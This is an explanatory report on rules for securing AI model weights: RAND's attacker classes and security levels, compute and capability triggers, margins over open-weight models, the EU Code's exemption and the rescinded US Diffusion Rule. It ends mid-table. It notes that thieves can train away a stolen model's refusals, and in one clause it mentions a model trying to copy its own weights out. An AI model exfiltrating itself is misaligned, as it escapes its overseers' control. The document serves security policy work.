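# Tying the security of AI model weights to a model's lead over the frontier and over open-weight models

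## Model weights and the rules for guarding them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run and alter the model without its developer. Governments and AI companies have therefore begun to write rules about how well developers must guard weights. Strong security is slow and expensive to put in place, so the rules also have to specify which models need it. Some rules base this only on the model itself, using the amount of computation that went into training it or what it can do in tests. Others compare it with other models, so a developer might have to protect a model very strongly if it is well ahead of everyone else's, but rather little if it is no better than one that anyone can download for free.

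Basing a developer's security duties on how its model compares with others is appealing, because there seems little point in paying to protect a model's weights when anyone can get an equally capable model for free. But it makes those duties depend on other developers' models, including ones they haven't disclosed.

### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers in a large network that training adjusts until the network does well on its training data. They are stored in a file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, puts the leading models' files in the terabytes. Later standards and company policies have borrowed the report's vocabulary. The file holds the results of nearly everything a developer pays for, including computing power, data and improvements in method. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and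 nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which are now old models.

Someone with a copy of the weights skips all of that. According to RAND, they still need the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words of text). Developers struggle to keep the architecture secret because many of the staff have to know it, it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

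Stolen know-how is worth less on the first day. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, compare the theft of weights with the theft of the methods behind them. A training recipe is of little use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, whereas a frontier model's weights give "immediate, deployable capability". (In the long run the recipe may be worth more, because it also works for the next model.)

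A stolen copy also lacks most of the restraints on the original. People normally use a commercial model by sending text to the developer's computers and getting text back, which lets the developer watch for misuse, filter the answers and close accounts. The developer can do none of this when someone else runs a stolen copy. It has usually also trained the model to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the copy can train the refusals away. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, gives this as a reason for protecting weights. It says that once weights are out, people may be able to remove any safeguard, whether trained into the model or deployed alongside it, and threat actors may gain access to any dangerous abilities the model has.

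A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, even if millions of people use the model through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so its developer has chosen to give up the controls that a theft would take away.

A developer cannot recall leaked weights, because anyone with a copy can make more and the developer cannot disable copies on other people's computers. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Legal takedown requests offer limited help. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, their effectiveness depends on a model's size and use, since very large or heavily used models are more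 likely to run in commercial data centres. Such requests might make it harder to host a huge stolen model publicly, but they would do little to stop an intelligence service with its own computers. The victim also might not know where to send a request, since most advanced attackers, according to RAND, stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

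RAND bases its security levels for model weights on the attackers they must stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery to an armed break-in. They then assessed how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, which they called operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number.

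| Level | What it should stop | Rough size of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with sensitive access and far fewer resources |
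| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

SL3 adds protection against insiders. At SL2 a developer keeps the weights on servers, encrypts them and logs who accesses them, but RAND's threat model excludes the company's own staff, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3 the developer lets fewer people reach the weights and makes them work through software that resists copying. At SL4 the developer no longer relies on software for the critical parts and physically limits how fast data can leave. At SL5 the developer stores the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no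 outside connection.

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is partly the attacker's motive. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. Whether a model needs SL5 therefore depends on how highly a foreign government prioritizes stealing it. A government that already has an equally good model, or can download one, presumably gives it lower priority. This is one way other models might matter in a scheme based on attackers.

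The upper levels are also much less certain than they look in the table. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, and SL5 only as one that could "plausibly be claimed" to. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about nearly everything at the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

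Nobody has replaced the scale since. RAND's June 2024 revision added acknowledgments, corrected the formatting and added to an appendix. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the attacker classes and levels unchanged but relabel the levels WSL1 to WSL5 (W for weights) to distinguish them from a parallel scale for guarding research methods. The most substantial elaboration is of the top level, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force with members from the AI industry. It sets out what a developer would have to start building now to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, and aims to let a company switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. The design includes a physical cap on outgoing data, so that the weights cannot leave even if the other defences fail.

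Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set the capability thresholds that call for SL5. RAND likewise states that its security levels do not in themselves imply which outcomes a developer should aim for. The levels describe how to stop a given attacker, but someone else must decide which models need protection from which attackers.

### Four kinds of trigger

That missing piece is a trigger: the condition under which a model has to have stronger security. There are four main kinds.

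The simplest measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A developer can count it, and can forecast it before training begins. Its main weakness is that training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of *C* operations to cover models with a certain level of ability. If that pace continues, the compute needed will halve three times in two years, and a developer can then reach the same ability with *C*/8 operations, far below the threshold. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with, by public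 reports, about a tenth of the compute.

Effective compute is an attempt to repair this. It multiplies the raw count by a factor for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain over a reference year

A model trained with 10 units of compute, using methods three times as efficient as those of the reference year, counts as having 30 units of effective compute. According to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, efficiency has been improving about threefold a year and the training compute of frontier models has been growing about fivefold, so effective compute at the frontier has been rising roughly fifteenfold a year. The main weakness of this measure is that the efficiency factor is an estimate, and the developers, who are best placed to make it, keep their methods secret.

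A developer can instead base security on tests of what the model does, without considering the inputs. Google mainly takes this approach, defining "critical capability levels" and recommending a security level for each. It uses RAND's scale to set goals, not as a checklist of measures. Google recommends "2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, for a model that gives poorly or moderately resourced people enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add expected harm on a severe scale. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI.

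It may seem odd that weapons get the lowest of these. Google's reasoning is that the people whom such a model would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves, so the lock needs to be only as strong as they are. (This works only if nobody stronger steals the weights and passes them on.)

The main weakness of tested capability is that others may get more out of a model than its testers did. Google acknowledges that other actors may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than a company puts into assessing risk, and that its own assessments will often involve some subjective judgement.

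Compute, effective compute and tested capability are all absolute triggers, because the security they require depends only on the model itself. The remaining kind, a frontier-relative trigger, compares the model with other models. The frontier is the set of the most capable models in existence, and the trigger's effect depends greatly on whether the rule counts models that developers have not released. The main weakness of a frontier-relative trigger is that the duty depends on facts about other developers' models, which those developers can conceal or change overnight.

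A company can start from an absolute trigger and still end up comparing its model with others. Google's capability levels are absolute, but Google says it may adjust the recommended security if a model has no abilities meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker protection. Google reasons that guarding such a model better would have limited benefit.

### The field in December 2026

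On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model, according to a tally in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was further back. Chinese models also hold most of the top places for popularity on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing open models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The leading developers have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka notes that these developers may have reached the scores in the tally earlier than the public dates suggest.

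Those unreleased models are an immediate problem for any comparative rule. Someone has to establish the margin, meaning how far a model is ahead of the best other model, and it is unclear whether anyone can do so when other developers may be hiding their best work.

Even with a reliable margin, a comparative rule assumes that guarding a model's weights against theft loses its point once anyone can download a different model of about the same ability. RAND wrote in 2024 that there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has made it public. That is hard to dispute, but it concerns copies of the same model, and the reasoning may not hold for a different one.

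## What a model's margin over the frontier is

Put exactly, the margin of a model A is its score minus the best score in a comparison group:

margin of A = score of A − highest score among the other models in the group

A positive margin means that A is ahead of every other model in the group, and a negative one means that at least one of them is ahead of A. The sign can change depending on which models are included in the group, what the score measures, or whether testers evaluate the models as released or first make the changes a thief would make.

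### Which models to compare with

Adding models to the group can raise the best score but never lower it, so the margin can only shrink or stay the same. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an idea of how much this matters. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. In July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%.

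| Comparison group | Best other model | Its score | Margin of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | +16.7 |
| The same, plus closed models open to the public | GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | −2.6 |
| The same, plus models with restricted access | Mythos Preview | 57.2% | −19.1 |

Opus 4.8 was well ahead, slightly behind or far behind, depending on the comparison. Mythos Preview is also Anthropic's, so a rule would have to specify whether a developer's own models count in the comparison. Including secret models could only have lowered the margin.

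The right models to compare against depend on who might steal the weights. A comparison with open-weight models shows what a thief would gain over what anyone can get for free. A comparison that includes secret models is more relevant when the thief is a government whose own laboratories may already have something as good. RAND defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development, which leaves open whether secret models count.

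The group of models used for comparison can also change over time or stay fixed. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) read this as a changing group because, they argue, legislators who meant the models of a particular date would have named the date. By contrast, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the leading models of early 2024 as the example of a reference point in its template policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. With a fixed group, the rule works like an absolute trigger even though its wording is comparative.

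### What to measure

The score could be training compute, and people then usually give the margin as a ratio. It could also be a general index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or a test of one dangerous skill. The margin could instead be a lag, measured as the number of months since the leaders reached the follower's current level.

These measures disagree even about the same model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one from four months earlier. Measured in months, it was closer to the leaders in hacking than in overall capability. Measured in percentage points, however, it was further behind in hacking than in mathematics. It scored nearly 17 points below Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench but was within about two points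 of it on each of three mathematics tests. The mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the two models, which both scored above 95%. In hacking, the leaders had been improving so fast that they opened a large gap in points in only a few months.

Hacking involves several skills, and a model's margin can differ between them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. In biology, the margin was already small in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge on which the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b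 scored 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model.

Another problem with a general index is that developers aim at the tests in it. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that Chinese developers of open models can keep up wherever someone can build training exercises that resemble a popular benchmark. Lambert calls their models strong, but presumes that these developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do. Their models are very far behind on some less familiar tests. If this is right, a popular index will tend to understate the margin of the leading closed models, and a rule based on it will tend to require too little security.

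### In what condition to test

A thief can remove a stolen model's refusals, give it tools, and spend months working out how to get the most from it. Tests for weight security should measure what the model can do under those conditions, and METR's template comes close to this. Under the template, a developer trying to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability must make the kind of effort that a malicious actor with the weights and code might make, including fine-tuning the model on harmful tasks.

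Published comparisons mostly don't go this far. CAISI turned off the filters around the closed American models but didn't remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

Testers need to put the same effort into drawing out the capabilities of both models being compared. If they work hard on model A but put little effort into its open-weight rival, A's margin comes out too large. If they do the reverse, the margin comes out too small, and the rule may exempt a model that deserves protection. A developer knows its own model best, which makes the first error more likely, but a developer hoping to avoid the cost of security has a reason to make the second.

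Small details of how a model is tested can change its score by more than a small margin. CAISI found that mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a particular prompt from Z.ai, which is more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on those tests. Large margins are probably more reliable. Heim and Koessler expect that improvements after training will rarely let a model overtake one trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

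### Why "less capable" is not a simple order

It is natural to talk as if models stood on a ladder, with each one above or below the next. But a model can be better at one thing and worse at another. Here is an invented example, in which B is the only open-weight model:

| | General index | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (closed) | 70 | 40 | 65 |
| Model B (open-weight) | 74 | 60 | 55 |
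| Margin of A over B | −4 | −20 | +10 |

Suppose a rule exempts A from strong security if it is less capable than B. A is behind on the general index, so it is exempt. It is also behind on the average of just the two dangerous skills, with 52.5 to B's 57.5. Yet anyone who stole A would get hacking ability that they could not download. A rule that exempts A only if B matches it in *every* dangerous skill would keep the protection in place, because A's largest margin is +10, in cyber.

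The average also depends on the weights that someone gives to the skills. If cyber has weight *w* and biology has weight 1 − *w*, A's average margin is

10*w* − 20(1 − *w*) = 30*w* − 20

which is positive only when *w* is more than two thirds. So whoever picks the weights decides whether A needs guarding. A skill-by-skill rule avoids this choice and is always at least as strict: if B matches A in every skill, B also matches it on any average of those skills, but the reverse doesn't hold.

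Rankings commonly cross like this. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a set of vision tests, the best open-weight models beat the best closed ones at locating objects in an image, by 87.0 to 81.6, but trailed them by 11.3 points at tracking a single object over time. Neither result would be a reason to guard a model's weights, but there is no obvious reason to expect rankings on dangerous skills to be more consistent.

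In practice, METR's template works skill by skill. A developer behind the leaders sets a maximum score for each of several general benchmarks and for tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research. Its model counts as "pre-frontier" only if it scores below every maximum. A single score above its maximum triggers more thorough testing, and the security needed then depends on which dangerous ability the developer finds or cannot rule out. Security should stop most cybercrime groups and insiders if that ability relates to chemical or biological weapons, and even the top-priority operations of state hackers if it is automated AI research. The template sometimes lets a developer argue from general ability instead, by comparing its model with one that someone has already tested thoroughly. That seems a reasonable shortcut when the general margin is large.

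The drawback of comparing models skill by skill is that random test error can make a model appear to lead when it doesn't. Suppose A and B are equally good at five dangerous skills, and each test has some independent random error. A then has an even chance of scoring higher on any one test, and a 31 in 32 chance of scoring higher on at least one. Unless the rule tolerates small leads, almost no model would qualify for an exemption, and setting that tolerance means deciding how much extra danger to accept.

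A rule must also specify whether a single open-weight model has to match A in everything. If the example also includes a second open-weight model, C, with 30 in biology and 70 in cyber, then some open model beats A in each skill, but none beats it in both. A adds little if an attacker can give the biology to B and the hacking to C, but it may add more if the same job needs both skills at once. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models with slightly different abilities could do more harm together than either could alone, so a stolen model may be worth more to someone who already has a good open one.

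### Marginal risk and lead time

A model's margin is a difference in scores and is distinct from its marginal risk, which Williams and colleagues define as the difference in risk relative to some baseline. That baseline might be a competitor's model, the developer's own previous model, or the state of the world in some earlier year. For example, a model that is far ahead at tracking objects or writing poetry has a large margin on those tests but adds almost no risk of catastrophe.

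A small margin can also matter a great deal. AISI tests models on a simulated attack on a company's network, which takes 32 sequential steps. A model that stalls two steps from the end scores nearly as well as one that finishes, but only the second completes the attack.

Nor does a margin show how long it will last. That is the lead time, and if followers improve at a steady rate it is simply

lead time = margin ÷ followers' rate of improvement

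If A is 10 points ahead and the followers gain 2 points a month, they need five months to reach A's present score. If they gain 1 point a month, they need ten. The lag, which is the usual measure, is how long ago the leaders passed the followers' present score, so it depends on the leaders' speed. If the leaders had built the same margin by gaining 4 points a month, the lag would be two and a half months, but followers gaining 2 points a month would still need five months to reach A's present score.

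The difference matters because people use lags to plan. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare before others can get the same abilities without safeguards. But it also warns that its figure of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Lead time is more useful for security because it indicates how long the weights will remain better than any free model. If a company with a lead time of five months took the six months that the draft SL5 standard allows for switching on SL5, open models would catch up before it finished.

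### Proposals to set thresholds by distance

The most detailed proposal uses compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) discusses "frontier-connected thresholds", which cover any model within a set distance of the largest training run to date. In its example, a model trained during a three-month period faces extra reporting or transparency requirements if it used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model that existed when the period began.

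A frontier-connected threshold is attractive because it keeps the workload steady, whereas a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, compared with about 30 in April 2025. For the frontier-connected threshold, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% range is 6 to 35.

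Much of that stability comes from their assumptions. They forecast the total compute that will go into training, then divide it among models according to their size relative to the largest one, in roughly the proportions of 2017–2023. If those proportions hold, the number of models near the top should change little. The actual number within a factor of ten of the largest run varied much more from 2020 to 2023, when the yearly counts were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

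A threshold like this also stops covering models that have not become any safer. The compute used to train leading models is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a model that matches today's largest training run would fall outside the tenfold band in about a year and a half. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between the two kinds of threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more strongly against judging models only by comparison with existing ones. If every release sets the baseline for the next, many small increases could add up to a very large one, and developers cannot withdraw open weights if the total proves too large.

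Heim and Koessler would give regulators more discretion. They describe a threshold that moves automatically with the highest-compute model, or stays at a tenth of its compute, but they want regulators to be able to adjust it as they learn which models are dangerous. They pay attention to the frontier because models beyond it may have abilities nobody has seen before. For security, they would use compute only as a first filter, and let a company relax its protections after showing that its model falls short of a specific, absolute level of ability.

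*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses closeness to the frontier in decisions about open release. The Chinese organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai. It covers only open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in areas relevant to risk, so a high general score would not by itself bring a model into scope. The aim is to concentrate on the releases with the most at stake and leave the rest of the open ecosystem alone.

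Only one of these proposals ties the security of weights directly to a margin, and that margin is over the company's own public models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential AI security", under which a company would give stronger protection to any model in internal use that poses more risk than its best public model. The protection would have to be at least enough to defeat OC4 attackers (leading state hackers), which is one level above the paper's estimate of about SL3 for current security at the leading companies. The paper argues that the most dangerous models are probably the unreleased ones, which get little outside scrutiny. It also argues that companies may resist securing everything at once, and that starting with a few models would let them try out the stricter regime first.

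The idea builds on *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which uses a similar comparison to decide which internal systems a developer should report on. A system is in scope if it is riskier than anything the developer has released publicly, whether because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or learned in a way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out. The report should be more detailed when the increase in risk is larger.

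This baseline works better for reporting than for protecting weights from theft. A version of a public model without its refusals counts as riskier under both schemes, but a thief who took the ordinary version could train the refusals away, so the two sets of weights are worth about the same to steal. Also, once a company offers its best internal model to the public as a service, that model becomes the new baseline. Differential security would then stop requiring the stronger protection, even though the weights are still secret and just as useful to a thief as before.

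## Rules that exempt models no better than an open one

Two official texts have included an open-weight exemption, a clause that lifts security duties from a model less capable than some open-weight model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lifts the duty to secure a model when some downloadable model is more capable, but it doesn't define how to compare capabilities. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of the largest closed models but exempted those trained with less compute than the largest open-weight model. It defined this comparison in detail, but training compute is only a proxy for capability.

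### The exemption in the EU's Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has it if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

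Commitment 6 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers security. The full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Signatories commit to protecting their models and the physical infrastructure behind them well enough to keep the risks from theft and leaks acceptable. They must name the attackers they are defending against, including insiders and outside groups of about the same size and budget as RAND's OC3 attackers, so the minimum is roughly SL3. The measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, and background checks on staff who can reach them.

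A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. If it only equals the best open-weight model, its developer still has to guard it.

Under the Code, the duty applies to a model only if no open-weight model is better. METR (2025) paraphrases the duty as covering models with capabilities "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model", which could be misread to mean that it starts once a model matches any open model, however weak.

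The exemption also covers the whole commitment. A developer whose model is slightly behind the best open one can skip even the measures against dangers other than theft by outsiders, such as sabotage of the training data and attempts by the model to copy its own weights out.

But the rest of the Code still applies, so an exempt developer can't ignore theft. It must assess the model's systemic risks, and the Code lists vulnerability to theft as one possible source of them. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced them. It must also report any serious security breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, within five days.

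If a model isn't exempt, its developer must protect the weights until they are published or securely deleted, even after taking the model out of service. A copy of an old model on a backup drive still needs protection until someone deletes it or a better open model comes out.

When the duty starts is less obvious. A new model begins training with almost no ability and, if it is going to lead, overtakes the best open models partway through. According to the Code's glossary, comparisons under Commitment 6 are between single versions of models. If each saved stage of training counts as a version, only the early ones are exempt. The Code lets developers phase in security as a model improves, but they can't build SL3 protection in the middle of a training run. A developer that expects to finish ahead of the open models therefore probably needs that protection in place from the start.

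### What "inferior" could mean

The chapter doesn't define "inferior", so it isn't clear whether a model has to be behind overall or in every dangerous skill. Model A in the earlier invented example would be exempt on the first reading but not on the second.

The Code's recitals, which set out its principles, favour a strict reading. They call for interpreting every commitment in light of the aim of mitigating systemic risk, and they invoke the precautionary principle where data are lacking. Exempting a model that leads all open models in hacking would be hard to reconcile with that aim. The Code also lists 14 capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk, including offensive hacking, help with weapons and automating AI research, and a skill-by-skill test could start from that list. This is only an interpretation, though, and a company looking to save money could defend a looser one.

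The glossary limits which open models count. The comparison is with a single version, so a developer can't rely on one open model that beats its own at biology and another that beats it at hacking. In this chapter, "model" means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so the open model has to be one too, which excludes a small specialist model that is better at designing proteins.

The choice of which version of the closed model to compare is more of a problem. Versions can differ in their fine-tuning, tools and safeguards. A developer might test a version without tools and find it inferior to the open model, although a thief could easily add the tools back. For its main risk evaluations, the Code requires developers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, but it doesn't explicitly extend this requirement to the security exemption.

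The rules do contain a precise comparison for another purpose. A developer may skip some evaluation and reporting work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks are already acceptable.

| | Security exemption | "Similarly safe or safer" |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Any one downloadable model with systemic risk | A reference model with acceptable risk |
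| Scores | Not specified | No higher on any relevant benchmark, general or risk-specific |
| A tie | Not exempt | Qualifies |
| Allowance for error | Not specified | A "sufficiently wide safety margin" |
| Knowledge of the other model | Not specified | Enough about its design, abilities and safeguards |
| Explanation to the regulator | Not specifically required | Required in the model report |
| If the reference model loses its status | No provision | Six months to find another or comply in full |

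A cautious company could use these benchmarks and the safety margin for the security exemption. But it doesn't have to, and the Code doesn't specifically require it to tell the regulator how it made the comparison. The lack of an allowance for error matters most for models close to the open-weight frontier. Suppose a closed model scores one point below the best open one on a test that is accurate to within two points. The developer could claim the exemption on the measured score, while a regulator could invoke the precautionary principle to argue that the difference is too small to show that the model qualifies.

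The number of models in this position is likely to grow. The chapter's chairs say in a statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers of the most advanced models. They warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Many of those will presumably be weaker than the best open model, and the exemption would free their developers from the Code's security duties, but not from its other duties.

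### The floor in the US Diffusion Rule

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added an entry to the list of controlled goods, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence, which the Bureau would have refused by default for most of the world.

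The rule was mainly about exports, and weights that stayed in the United States needed no licence. But it also let companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories receive weights without a licence if they met specified security conditions. They had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through any software with access to them. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the company had to narrow that interface to a few reviewed functions. A closed model outside the control was exempt from these conditions as well as the licence.

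The Bureau exempted open-weight models because it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that, for now, their benefits outweighed their risks. It reasoned that anyone hostile could download the best open model, so they would have "no incentive to divert" the weights of a weaker closed one. Excluding weaker closed models would also reduce their developers' costs.

That reasoning is about how powerful a model is, but the legal text compares numbers of operations. The control applied to a closed model if

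C ≥ the larger of 10^26 and F

where C is the number of operations used to train the closed model and F is a floor that depends on open models. To find F, one would identify the most capable open model, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. One would then work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. F is therefore not simply the compute that went into the open model. If its developer trained it wastefully, F is lower.

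F could rise but was not supposed to fall when methods improved. Suppose the best open model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so F is 3 × 10^26. If methods become three times as efficient over the next year, training a model of the same ability takes only 10^26 operations. If F fell to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would come under the control without having changed. The Bureau fixed the number to give developers certainty.

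The drawback of that certainty is that the rule can exempt better models. In the same example, a closed developer could use the new methods and train with 2.9 × 10^26 operations. That is equivalent to about 8.7 × 10^26 with the old methods, nearly three times what the open model needed. The closed model would probably be better than the open one, yet the control would not cover it. Secret methods would have a similar effect even without the fixed number. The Bureau noted that closed developers had private techniques that got more ability out of the same compute.

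It chose compute as "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider alternatives as they became available. Two more provisions dealt with cases where a model's total compute alone would be a misleading measure.

One rule exempted closed models built on open ones unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of F. For example, a company could take an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and add 2 × 10^25 of its own. The resulting model would be exempt even if the extra training made it much better than the open original, although a model trained from scratch with the same total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would fall under the control.

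The other concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating the data. If that other model's weights were secret, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trains a small model with 4 × 10^25 operations, largely on text from its own secret model, which took 8 × 10^25. The small model counts as having used more than 1.2 × 10^26, and the control applies. If the source model were open, the 8 × 10^25 wouldn't count.

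### How a developer would have classified its model

A developer with a model above 10^26 operations could classify it on its own by relying on any published guidance from the Bureau, or any published technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Otherwise, it could ask the Bureau for a ruling.

The developer would know C, but F would have been hard to find because it depends on a hypothetical training run. The rule doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or how to combine them. In the copy in AGORA's database of AI policies, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule's main entry refers to an "aggregate" of benchmarks, but the section on classification requests refers to an "average". The questions and answers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) wouldn't have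 helped much either, because they cover chips and data centres, not how to classify a model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would issue a replacement later. AGORA lists the rule as defunct.

### Trying the rules on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 illustrate how the floor would have worked. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in January 2026, about half a year after OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model. The research group Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of both and scored them on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the kind of benchmark aggregate that the US rule called for.

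| | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | about 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | about 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

GPT-5 took about eleven times as much compute but scored only 1.8 points higher. General progress in methods explains some of the difference in compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, half a year of progress accounts for a factor of about 1.7, leaving a factor of more than six. Some of the rest may come from Moonshot's own methods, from training on other models' outputs, or from what Lambert describes as open developers' tendency to aim at popular benchmarks.

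The compute estimates may also be wrong. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that developers often don't report training compute in a straightforward way, so Epoch has to estimate it. Epoch records its confidence in each estimate and classes the one for GPT-5 as speculative. If the true figure were about 50% higher, GPT-5 would pass 10^26 operations and come under the US control.

The result for the floor is much less sensitive. If Moonshot's methods are public, F is at most about 5.8 × 10^24, or one seventeenth of 10^26. Even if the best published methods were ten times less efficient than Moonshot's, F would only be 5.8 × 10^25. In both cases, the control would still start at 10^26, as it would without Kimi K2.5. An open model can come within two points of a leading closed one without easing the control on closed developers, because the more efficiently it reaches that level, the lower F is.

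The US and EU tests can therefore give opposite results. The table compares GPT-5 with two invented closed models, P and Q. Kimi K2.5 is the best open model, and the last column assumes that a regulator uses the ECI to decide which model is inferior.

| Closed model | Operations | ECI | US export control | EU security duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | No | Yes |
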